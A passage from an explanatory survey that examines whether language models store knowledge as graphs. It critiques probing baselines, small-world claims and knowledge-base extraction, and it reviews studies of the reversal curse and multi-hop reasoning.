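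The vectors come from training, and much of their structure may reflect how often words appear together. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names or two dates occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places or dates are, and this is enough to arrange months in a circle and places on a curved sheet. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof for simple word vectors to other kinds of symmetry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that hierarchical links between specific and general terms also arise from how often words appear together.

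Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, uses this idea as a control. He replaces a language model's representations with static word vectors, which summarise which words each word tends to appear near and stay the same in every sentence. On about 7,000 places and as many historical figures that were not used to train the probes, the static vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. The language models did considerably better, but much of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people and places with the same name, made up most of the difference.

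A map that only matches this baseline can still be real, because a language model has to learn geography from text, and word statistics are one way text conveys it. But a successful probe is then not evidence that the model has learned anything beyond those statistics. For a graph in a prompt, the corresponding baseline uses only the pairs of words that appear next to each other in the prompt, much as in Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be learned.

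### Control tasks for probes

A probe is another possible source of structure, because it can memorise the answers. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang measured how easily probes do this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict it. They called this a control task, and they defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When the real task was labelling parts of speech, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did almost the same on the real labels, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the random ones right.

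Hewitt and Liang also designed a control task for edges. A grammatical analysis links each word except the main one to the word it depends on. For the control, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word a rule: always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with a hidden layer predicted 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the meaningless ones, so its success with real links was no evidence that the representations contained a grammatical graph. Such a probe could be more selective with a much smaller hidden layer or suitable penalties on its weights.

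Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise, but not whether the property was already present in the token vectors or in word statistics, so later studies add other comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the whole analysis on 100 randomised networks, and Barenholtz tests probes on entire continents or periods left out of their training data. A probe that has only learned which words go with which country should fail on a new continent.

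### Small worlds from thresholds

Measured graphs also need controls, because thresholding similarities produces a graph from any set of vectors, even random ones. A high threshold gives few or no edges and a low one links everything, so the graph usually looks interesting at some threshold in between.

A graph's shape can also be misleading. In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) assigned normally distributed random numbers to pairs of nodes, with correlations only between pairs that shared a node, and linked the pairs whose numbers were above a threshold. The resulting networks had short paths, many triangles, and some nodes with far more links than others, which people often take as signs of complex organisation. However, clustering, the chance that two neighbours of a node are themselves linked, decreased as the networks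 grew.

Linking words by the similarity of their vectors makes clustering more likely. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012) points out that strong correlations between X and Y and between Y and Z force X and Z to be positively correlated. The same geometry applies to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If two words each have a similarity of 0.81 to a third, they are each about 36 degrees from it and so at most 72 degrees from each other, which means their similarity to each other is at least 0.31. This makes them more likely to be linked, whatever the vectors mean.

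*Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) reports that language models contain small-world networks, in which clustering is high and yet any two nodes are only a few steps apart. Sayeedi fed Wikipedia passages of 150 to 300 tokens to two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, then treated each token as a node and linked two tokens if the cosine similarity of their representations exceeded a threshold. A separate program chose two words with very different meanings in each passage, and Sayeedi counted the steps between them. At a threshold of 0.81, the two words were on average 4.93 steps apart in a late layer of Qwen, which the paper presents as proof of a small world.

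The paper does not compare its graphs with a null model, such as random graphs, shuffled representations or an untrained network. It also does not measure clustering, although its definition of a small world requires it. Short paths alone are unremarkable in graphs this small. In a random graph with 250 nodes and an average of five links per node, two nodes are typically about three and a half steps apart. The paper's average path length of 4.93 also covers only the 7.5% of word pairs connected by any path.

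Sayeedi compares the structure only with that of earlier layers, where the chosen words were almost never connected at the same threshold. But late representations tend to point in similar directions, as Sayeedi notes, so a fixed threshold will link more of them even if they are no more organised. The figures also conflict. For the same layer of Qwen at the same threshold, one table has 7.5% of pairs connected and another has 92.4%, with an average of 3.42 steps. The 92.4% and 3.42 figures appear again as the result for a different dataset. The study therefore provides no good evidence of a small world, let alone of a graph of concepts.

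A better test would use a null model that preserves the structure that similarities produce by themselves. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, compared three null models for networks of brain regions. The usual one rewires the edges at random while keeping each node's number of links. This destroys the triangles that correlation creates automatically, so the real network looks more clustered than it should. Another shuffles the original data and repeats the whole analysis. For Sayeedi's graphs, that would mean shuffling each coordinate's values among the tokens, which keeps the directions the tokens share but breaks up their individual patterns. Hosseini and Kesler consider none of the three perfect. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) also calls for null models that allow for high clustering in randomly generated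 networks.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, avoid some of these problems. They use attention heads instead of words as nodes, keep the same proportion of edges in every graph, and measure clustering as well as path length. Across models and stages of training, a higher small-world index was associated with better predictions on a reasoning test. But they use the rewiring method, citing Hosseini and Kesler, who warn against it for networks of this kind, so the index is probably too high. This need not create a false trend, since every language model's graph is compared with the same type of null model. Still, when Hosseini and Kesler compared cancer survivors with healthy people, the choice of null model affected the differences between the groups and, in denser networks, which group scored higher.

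## Graphs built from a model's answers

A researcher can build a graph from a model without examining its internals, by asking it questions and recording the answers as triples. Fabio Petroni and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They turned known facts into sentences with a gap, like "Marie Curie was born in ___", and counted how often a model filled the gap correctly. Their test set, LAMA, has about 50,000 items. The score measures how much of an existing collection of facts a model can reproduce, but a test like this can only detect knowledge that somebody thought to ask about.

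Newer tests leave the question open. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave 20 models the names of 500 entities and asked for every fact they knew about each. Another model then compared the resulting triples with Wikipedia and other web pages. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. The reference texts supported 64.0% of its triples, and its triples covered 34.9% of the facts in those texts, more than any other model's. GPT-5 Nano wrote far fewer triples. The references supported 92.8% of them, but they covered only 8.9% of the facts.

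### Recursive extraction

Asking about one entity gives only one node and the edges around it. To get a whole graph, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, repeated the question for every new entity that turned up in the answers:

1. Put a seed entity in a queue. They chose the engineer Vannevar Bush.
2. Take the next entity from the queue and ask the model for all the facts it knows about it, as triples.
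3. Ask the model which objects in those triples are named entities, such as "MIT", and which are dates, numbers or phrases.
4. Add each named entity to the queue unless it has already been there.
5. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty or the search reaches a limit.
6. Merge duplicates.

The search reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it at depth 10, after 27 hours. By then they had asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million entities and received an empty answer for half of them. They used fixed rules to merge relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", which reduced the number of relations from 788,000 to 567,000. They also merged two entries for people if the entries had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common, as with "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy".

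The result was GPTKB. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built GPTKB 2.0 with a new way of merging entities, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*.

| Graph | Model asked for facts | Entities | Triples | Cost | Triples rated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% |
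| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | over $14,000 | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 94.5% |

The last column exaggerates the progress because the two graphs were checked differently. For GPTKB, a model judged each sampled triple from five search results and classed another 61% as "plausible", meaning the results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For GPTKB 2.0, a person checked 200 triples against web sources. The choice of model does matter, though. Hu and colleagues applied the same test to graphs of about 20,000 entities and found web support for 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78% of GPT-4o's.

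### Duplicates and contradictions

The first GPTKB has separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". Three of its triples give the river's length as 1,094 km, and two give it as 1,091 km. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examines the 100 million triples of GPTKB v1.5 and finds similar problems. Alternative names inflate the number of entities by at least 2%. The value of the relation "children" is sometimes a person and sometimes a number. Only 16% of the marriages appear in both directions. More than 4,000 family triples link a fictional character to a real person, or the reverse. For example, one names the historical Eliza Hamilton as the wife of Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton*.

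Some of these faults come from the procedure. The relation "founder" appears to hold in both directions because the merging step combined it with "founder of". The shift from character to person happens because the next prompt contains only a name. If a triple about an actor's films leads to "Munich", nothing in the next prompt indicates that it means Steven Spielberg's film and not the city.

GPTKB 2.0 therefore gives each entity an identifier and a short description. When a name comes up, it gives a model the triple the name came from and the five existing entities with the most similar names, and the model either picks one or marks the entity as new. This step reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, while keeping apart 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law". It also cut the number of eurozone members in the graph from 365 to 30, though the real number is 21.

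Hu and colleagues trace the problem to training on strings of text without identifiers, and conclude that language models "natively possess no representation of entities". Duplicates are weak evidence for this, because a model could represent the two Munichs differently internally and still print the same word for both. GPTKB 2.0 relies on a language model to tell them apart once the prompt supplies some context.

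### Whether repeated runs end and agree

Researchers have run each of the three large extractions only once, so nobody knows how similar a second run would be. But for the first GPTKB, they repeated the question about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The model gave about 21 triples in 52 runs and about 38 in another 32. Runs in the group of 52 shared, on average, about two thirds of their triples word for word.

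Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated whole extractions on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 share index. They measured the overlap between the entities A and B found in two runs as

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of shared entities divided by the number found in either run. If one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, then J = 1/4. The temple counts as two entities, so the researchers also counted near-synonyms as matches if the vectors for their names were similar enough.

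Ten runs on Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini found about 1,670 entities each, with a standard deviation of 202. Any two runs overlapped by only 0.33 on average, even though the researchers set the model to always choose its most likely token. About 58% of the entities matched when near-synonyms counted as matches. Runs from ten different seeds gave almost exactly the same figures, so varying the starting point added no disagreement. Sampling tokens at random added none either. When the researchers kept only the entities found in all three runs of a group, the matches between such groups rose to 75%.

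The low overlap is partly due to how the search works. If a run misses one entity, it may never reach the others it would have found through it, and this was the main reason sampled entities appeared in one run but not in another. Overlap was also higher for popular entities, at 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements in Wikidata and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata.

All 30 of these runs emptied their queues. But when the researchers asked about Babylon in Italian, German or French, the search was still running after 96 hours. The Italian run kept producing longer names for the same thing, such as "governo di Elam" (government of Elam) and then "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (government of Elam during the Babylonian period). Llama 4 Scout did not finish even in English. It had produced about 440,000 entities for ancient Babylon, including Iraq's central bank,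 which dates from 1947.

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) lets users run such extractions with the newer merging method. A search on Germany, starting from Berlin, ended after 6.3 days with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples. With Llama 3.3 70B, the Babylon searches in German and Italian also ended, even without the new merging, so the languages alone did not cause the earlier failures. The number of entities still depends on how similar names must be before they are merged. The standard version found an average of 662 entities for Babylon, while a version that merges only very similar names found 1,104.

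Different models agree less. *LLMpedia* (2026) applies the same kind of search to whole encyclopedia articles. In three sets of 120,000 articles, each set written by a different model, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three. Part of this low overlap must be due to where each search stopped. In a sample of articles by GPT-5-mini, the evidence was insufficient to settle 30.5% of the claims. *LLMpedia* treats such claims as knowledge that the check can't confirm. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later description of the project, Saeed and Razniewski concede that the claims could equally be plausible inventions, which is the safer reading.

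### Concept graphs without a seed

In *DecompressionLM*, Hong and You (2026) give a model only the name of a field, such as US law, and ask for related concepts. They supply no seed entity or list of relations. They then sample 8,192 short lists independently.

To spread the samples evenly, Hong and You give each list a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 50% to "tort", 30% to "contract" and 20% to "lien" as the first word. These words get the intervals from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, so a list numbered 0.6 starts with "contract". The program then divides the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 in the same way among the possible second words, and repeats this for each later word. Hong and You use the numbers 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, which fill the range more evenly than random numbers.

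Each line of a list becomes a node with an edge to the next line, and names with nearly the same spelling become one node. The edges therefore record only the order of the lines, so if a model listed its concepts alphabetically, the graph would link alphabetical neighbours. Hong and You check a sample of the nodes by searching for them in a database of US court documents, but they do not check the edges. Across 21 models, an average of 27.8% of the sampled concepts did not appear in any document.

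Hong and You mainly measure concept coverage, the number of different concepts in the lists. They use it to compare a model with compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely. With lists of up to 16 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B produced 384 legal concepts, while one compressed copy produced 1,052 and another 55. Compression is very unlikely to have taught the first copy 668 more concepts. It probably changed how readily the model lists concepts it already had, or what it makes up. Hong and You therefore say that coverage measures what a model brings up under a fixed procedure, not everything it has stored.

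They also argue that coverage reveals damage that perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, does not. That is true of some copies. One compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B listed 31% more concepts, while its perplexity rose only from 2.51 to 2.67. But for the copy whose coverage collapsed, perplexity rose to around 100,000, so it clearly showed the damage too.

Two runs on Qwen using the evenly spaced numbers, shifted slightly between runs, had an average overlap of 0.32. This is modestly higher than the 0.27 or so for ordinary sampling, and about the same as the overlap between the Babylon runs.

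### Knowledge homophily

Another approach keeps the graph fixed and asks which parts of it a model knows. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, took five existing knowledge graphs, three of general facts and two on pharmacology and politics. They turned each triple into a sentence and asked five models whether it was true. A triple scores 1 if the model answers "True" and 0 otherwise. An entity's score, K(v), is the average over all the triples in which it appears. The researchers then compare each entity with its neighbours:

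H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u

Suppose a model accepts every triple in the graph of the Curies except the one linking Pierre to Paris as his birthplace. Marie scores 1, because the model accepts both of her triples. Pierre and Paris score 0.5 each. Pierre differs from Marie by 0.5 and from Paris by 0, so his H is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Entities with more links tended to have higher scores. In their follow-up, *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025), Sahu, Qi and colleagues focus on the entities' neighbours. H was most often around 0.8. The researchers call this knowledge homophily, after the tendency of similar people to associate, and regard it as an intrinsic property of how models organise knowledge.

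H can reach 0.8 even when the links are random. For example, if nine in ten entities score 1 and the rest score 0, random links give an average H of 0.82. A program that answers "True" to everything gets an H of 1, because the scores count only answers to statements from the graph. Sahu and colleagues therefore compare each entity's real neighbours with an equal number of randomly chosen entities, and find that the real neighbours are significantly more similar to it.

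This comparison is flawed because linked entities always share at least one triple, while random pairs usually share none. In the Curie example, Pierre and Paris both lost half a point because of the same rejected triple. Suppose a model knows each triple with the same probability, independently of all others, and each entity has d triples. The scores of two entities linked by one triple then have a correlation of 1/d, which is 0.5 if each has two triples. Linked entities would therefore have more similar scores than random pairs even if the model's knowledge had no pattern. The effect could be large here, because the entity scores cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, as they would if many entities had only one or two triples. Leaving out the shared triple when comparing two entities would remove this effect.

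Even if some similarity remained, the graph came from outside the model. People and programs built these databases, partly from Wikipedia, and entities that are close in them tend to appear in the same kinds of text. In one example, a group of countries has uniformly high scores and a group of entities from football history has lower ones. A model that had only memorised separate sentences would show the same pattern if its training text contained more about countries than about old football matches. Sahu and colleagues suggest that well-connected entities score higher because they appear more often in training text. That would also explain why neighbours have similar scores, but their random baseline does not control for it. A better baseline would compare neighbours with pairs of entities that are not linked to each other but have as many links and appear about as often in the training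 text.

The researchers also trained programs to predict the scores. Across the five graphs, a program that used an entity's neighbours did only one to three percentage points better than one that used just a vector for the entity's text. The predictions still help in choosing facts to teach a model. When the researchers selected 4,000 triples for further training, the models had not recognised 61.2% of those chosen using neighbours, compared with 57.4% of those chosen without neighbours and 54.4% of those chosen at random.

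### From an extracted graph to a stored one

Getting a graph of millions of facts out of a model does not show that there is a graph inside it, because triples can also be extracted from ordinary prose. To prepare the reference facts for *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski had a language model extract triples from Wikipedia articles, which are sequences of sentences, and it found about 17 in the average article. One could also build a graph by phoning a librarian and asking about Vannevar Bush, then about everyone the librarian mentioned, whether the answers came from memory, a card index or a search engine.

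Asking a model about something that does not exist can even add it to the graph as a node. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 nonexistent entities, such as the Gulf of Varennes and the Milan Flying Public Transport System, with instructions to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject. GPT-5.4 nevertheless produced 213 triples about 22 of the entities, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43. It is hard to believe that these triples were already stored in the weights.

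Much of the form also comes from the prompt. The answers are triples because the researchers ask for triples. When they also supplied a list of permitted relations, 98% to 99% of GPT-5.4's triples followed it. The GPTKB prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50. GPTKB 2.0 contains the relation "distanceToDresden", which links Chemnitz to "75km". A distance involves two places and a number, so the model had to put one of the places in the relation's name to fit the fact into a triple.

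Extraction therefore establishes the weakest of the four claims, that a researcher can write a model's answers as a graph. The contradictions count against the second, that the answers cohere. Hu and colleagues would accept "belief base" as a name for GPTKB. They say its contents meet only a minimal definition of knowledge, one of several that *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts from philosophy. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) argues for such extractions in general and presents them as "symbolic approximations" of a model.

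A better version of the argument relies on prompts that give only an entity's name, because correct facts in the answer must then come from the weights. GPTKB v1.5 used such prompts, and judging by the sampled accuracy, tens of millions of its triples are true. Different seeds lead to much the same entities, so the result depends little on where the search began. The graphs also reflect the training text. Dates in GPTKB v1.5 become much rarer around June 2024, where GPT-4.1's training data ends, and peak unexpectedly at 1753 and 1758, the years of the two books by Linnaeus that underlie the modern naming of plants and animals. Any account of what a model stores has to explain regularities like these, and saying that the model makes up answers as it goes along does not explain them.

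In the Babylon experiments, about 28% of the entities matched across languages after translation into English, compared with 58% between repeated runs in English. This gap is also a problem for accounts that credit the model with a single tidy graph, because if the model used the same facts in every language, the two rates should be about equal. Errors in translation may explain part of the gap.

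Missing edges are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities when it did little reasoning before answering, but for only 15 when it reasoned more, although the weights were the same. Researchers often call an extracted graph a lower bound on what a model has learned. That is fair for the correct triples, but not for the total, which also counts incorrect ones such as those about the Gulf of Varennes.

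Repeatable graphs also don't show that a model links its facts together. The program imagined earlier, which decrypts one row of a consistent table at a time, would give identical graphs on every run, from any seed and in any order, yet it would contain no links from one fact to the next. To find out whether a language model is different, researchers have to go beyond collecting its facts one by one and reverse them, combine them, or change one and see what happens to the others.

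## Whether stored facts connect as a graph's edges do

If a model stored the five facts about the Curies as one graph, its answers would obey at least four constraints:

- **Inverses agree.** A model that names Pierre as Marie's husband also names Marie as Pierre's wife.
- **Edges form paths.** A model that knows where Pierre was born and which country has Paris as its capital can combine the two facts.
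- **Changes spread.** If someone moves Pierre's birthplace to Warsaw, the country at the end of that path changes from France to Poland.
- **Names don't matter.** "Marie Curie", "Maria Skłodowska" and "Pierre Curie's wife" lead to the same facts, in French as well as in English.

A database with identifiers and a rule for inverses meets all four, because it uses the same entry to answer every question about a fact. A language model could do the same, or it could store a separate answer for each kind of question. The experiments below are therefore most informative when they examine both a model's answers and its internal states.

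### How a model recalls one fact

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's representation separately. Between 2021 and 2023, Mor Geva, Kevin Meng and others developed the usual account of how transformers recall facts, which *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Suppose the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the". The feed-forward networks first add facts about Davis, including his instrument and birthplace, to the representation of the last token of his name. What they add depends mainly on the name, and little on the text before it. Information about the relation then reaches the end of the prompt, where attention heads pick out the matching fact, and the model outputs "trumpet".

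On this account, the enriched representation resembles an encyclopedia entry. The entry for Davis mentions the trumpet, but the entry for the trumpet need not mention him.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the last step is the same for every subject of a relation. They approximated it with

o ≈ βWᵣs + bᵣ

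where s is the subject's representation at a middle layer and o is the final representation, from which the model predicts the next token. The matrix Wᵣ and the vector bᵣ belong to the relation r, such as "plays the instrument", and β is a scaling factor. To find Wᵣ, the researchers measured how small changes in s affected o in eight examples and took the average. If the formula works for musicians outside those examples, one function does the job of an edge label.

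Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula on 47 relations, mostly using GPT-J, a model from 2021. For 48% of the relations, the formula predicted the model's own answer for a majority of subjects. No linear method matched the model's answers about companies' chief executives more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The researchers suggest that relations with a very large range of possible answers, such as names of people, may need a more complicated computation.

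The researchers also used the map in reverse, calculating from Wᵣ a change to Davis's representation that would make the model name the guitar as his instrument. Such changes worked about as well as replacing the representation with that of another subject, in this case the guitarist Cat Stevens. For the relations that fit the formula, this is good evidence that the model uses what the map describes.

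Even so, the map may work more because of the subject than because of the relation. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B and found agreement of 87.5% for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. They then built a similar map from the neutral prompt "… is known for", using no information about the relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's eventual answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the relation's own map. A relation therefore tends to look linear when its answer is already prominent in the representation of the subject. The test also checks only the first token, which makes some successes easier than they look. When asked where 91 people had studied, the model began 54 of its answers with "University".

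### A graph for every layer

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, try to read whole facts from a model's representations and draw them as a graph that changes from layer to layer. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B:

1. Give the model a claim, such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", and ask whether it is true. Record the representations at every layer.
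2. Choose a layer and add up its representations of the claim's nouns and verbs, using only the last token of each word.
3. Start a second run with a prompt that contains three worked examples and the letter "x" in place of a claim. Replace the input vector for "x" with the sum.
4. Let the model write a verdict and a list of facts, such as IsDate(Christmas Day, December 25), and turn the facts into triples.
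5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer and arrange the graphs in order.

The first three layers mostly gave facts about single words or no usable output. Facts about the claim's subject appeared in the middle layers and became more relevant to the claim. More than 90% of the outputs from the last few layers were unusable.

One claim was that George Lucas founded a visual effects company. At layer 9, the graph linked Lucas to Industrial Light & Magic but treated its abbreviation, ILM, as another company. At layer 19, it identified only ILM as a special effects company and linked Lucas only to the full name. The model's final answer merged the two companies but lost the link to their founder. Splitting the company into two nodes had apparently broken the path from Lucas to special effects, a kind of error that a graph makes easy to see.

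However, the graph at layer 9 may contain facts that the representations at layer 9 did not. The sum enters the second run at the bottom, so the model processes it through all its layers again and can retrieve more facts. The prompt also asks for facts in a fixed format, and some outputs described the Beatles, who appeared in one of the examples. Bronzini and colleagues had no correct graph to compare with and could judge relevance only by reading the results. The method is useful for finding possible errors, but the graph's edges are still the model's answers to a prompt.

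### Reversing an edge

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested inverses by fine-tuning GPT-3, which means training it further, on facts about people who do not exist. In one group of 30 facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another group the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings but always in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model then answered questions in both directions:

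| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers reversed a fact and asked for the name, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more examples did not help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt.

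The researchers also tested models on real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second figure covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so the comparison favours the first direction. Llama-1 models, which were not used to choose the pairs, showed a similar gap.

A fair test of reversal needs a reversed statement that follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B does not always produce one. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" implies that Warsaw is her birthplace, but not that "Marie Curie" is the best answer to "Who was born in Warsaw?" Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts in which each description belongs to only one person.

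Most explanations of the reversal curse start with next-token prediction, as *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) did early on. A model that reads "Alice's husband is Bob" learns to produce "Bob" after "Alice", but nothing in that sentence trains it to produce "Alice" after "Bob". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a transformer with one layer and fixed attention. In that model, the weights that lead from Alice to Bob are separate from those that lead from Bob to Alice, so after training only in the forward direction, it gives every possible wife of Bob the same score.

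Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data changes the solution that training reaches. Ma and colleagues prove that, with these statements added, their small transformer reverses the facts correctly. A pretrained model with a billion weights went from almost no correct reversals to 50%. The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, which gives the small transformer a strong hint that the relations are inverses. Even with that hint, training on the forward facts alone did not enable it to reverse them.

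Another remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They argue that even training on trillions of tokens would not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders.

A model that learns to answer reversed questions may still not store each fact as a single edge. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry trained models to restore hidden words, which lets them learn from the words on both sides. On three sets of facts, this raised accuracy on reversed questions to between 16.7% and 100%, depending on the method and the set. But if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%. The internal state for a reversed fact also stayed far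 from the state for the original. With one of the two methods, a linear probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models appeared to have stored each fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

Some databases also store both directions separately, but an editor or a rule keeps them in agreement. Nothing in these experiments suggests that changing one of the model's entries would change the other. The evidence for two entries is limited to small models and linear comparisons, so the entries could still be linked in a more complicated way.

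Newer models reverse facts much better, at least facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally preceded it. Without reasoning before it answered, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

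In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. This doesn't quite follow. If a question asks which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club and offers Oasis as an option, a model that stores the fact only under Oasis can still answer correctly by checking what it has stored about each band. Ruling this out would require knowing how the model chose its answer.

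### Following a path

A two-hop question tests whether a model can join facts, provided that the model cannot answer from a shortcut. Asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might guess the United States because the two names often appear together in text, without working out the year or the host. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training, and had models answer without writing down any steps. The best models joined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge, the entity in the middle, was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

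How well a model follows a path between stored facts therefore depends heavily on the kind of node the path passes through. In an ordinary graph, a year would connect two facts as well as a country would.

Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that the order of the layers causes many of the failures. A model may identify the bridge only after the layers that hold the second fact have run. Copying the representation from a later layer back to an earlier one let the model answer up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong. That figure is generous because it counts a question as repaired if copying between any of the many pairs of layers worked. *Layer-Order Inversion* questions whether models resolve the hops in such a neat order.

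Models can fail two-hop questions even when they answer both single-hop questions correctly, a failure that *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also examines. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples, but it almost always failed if it had seen that fact only on its own, however long it was trained.

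The reason lay in the upper layers, which had learned to look up a fact from the bridge only for facts that had served as second hops. The lower layers identified the bridge correctly, and its representation became much the same whichever first fact led to it. The researchers could copy this representation from one question to another. In graph terms, the model had a shared node, but the edges leaving it were available in some layers and missing in others. When Zhang and colleagues made the model run the same four layers twice, it could use every fact in either position, and it succeeded on all kinds of two-hop questions.

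Without such reuse, models need much more training data to learn longer paths. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the data their small models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grew linearly. Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning are also harder to combine. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

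Large models have still improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts would mention Tesla and radon together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
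| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

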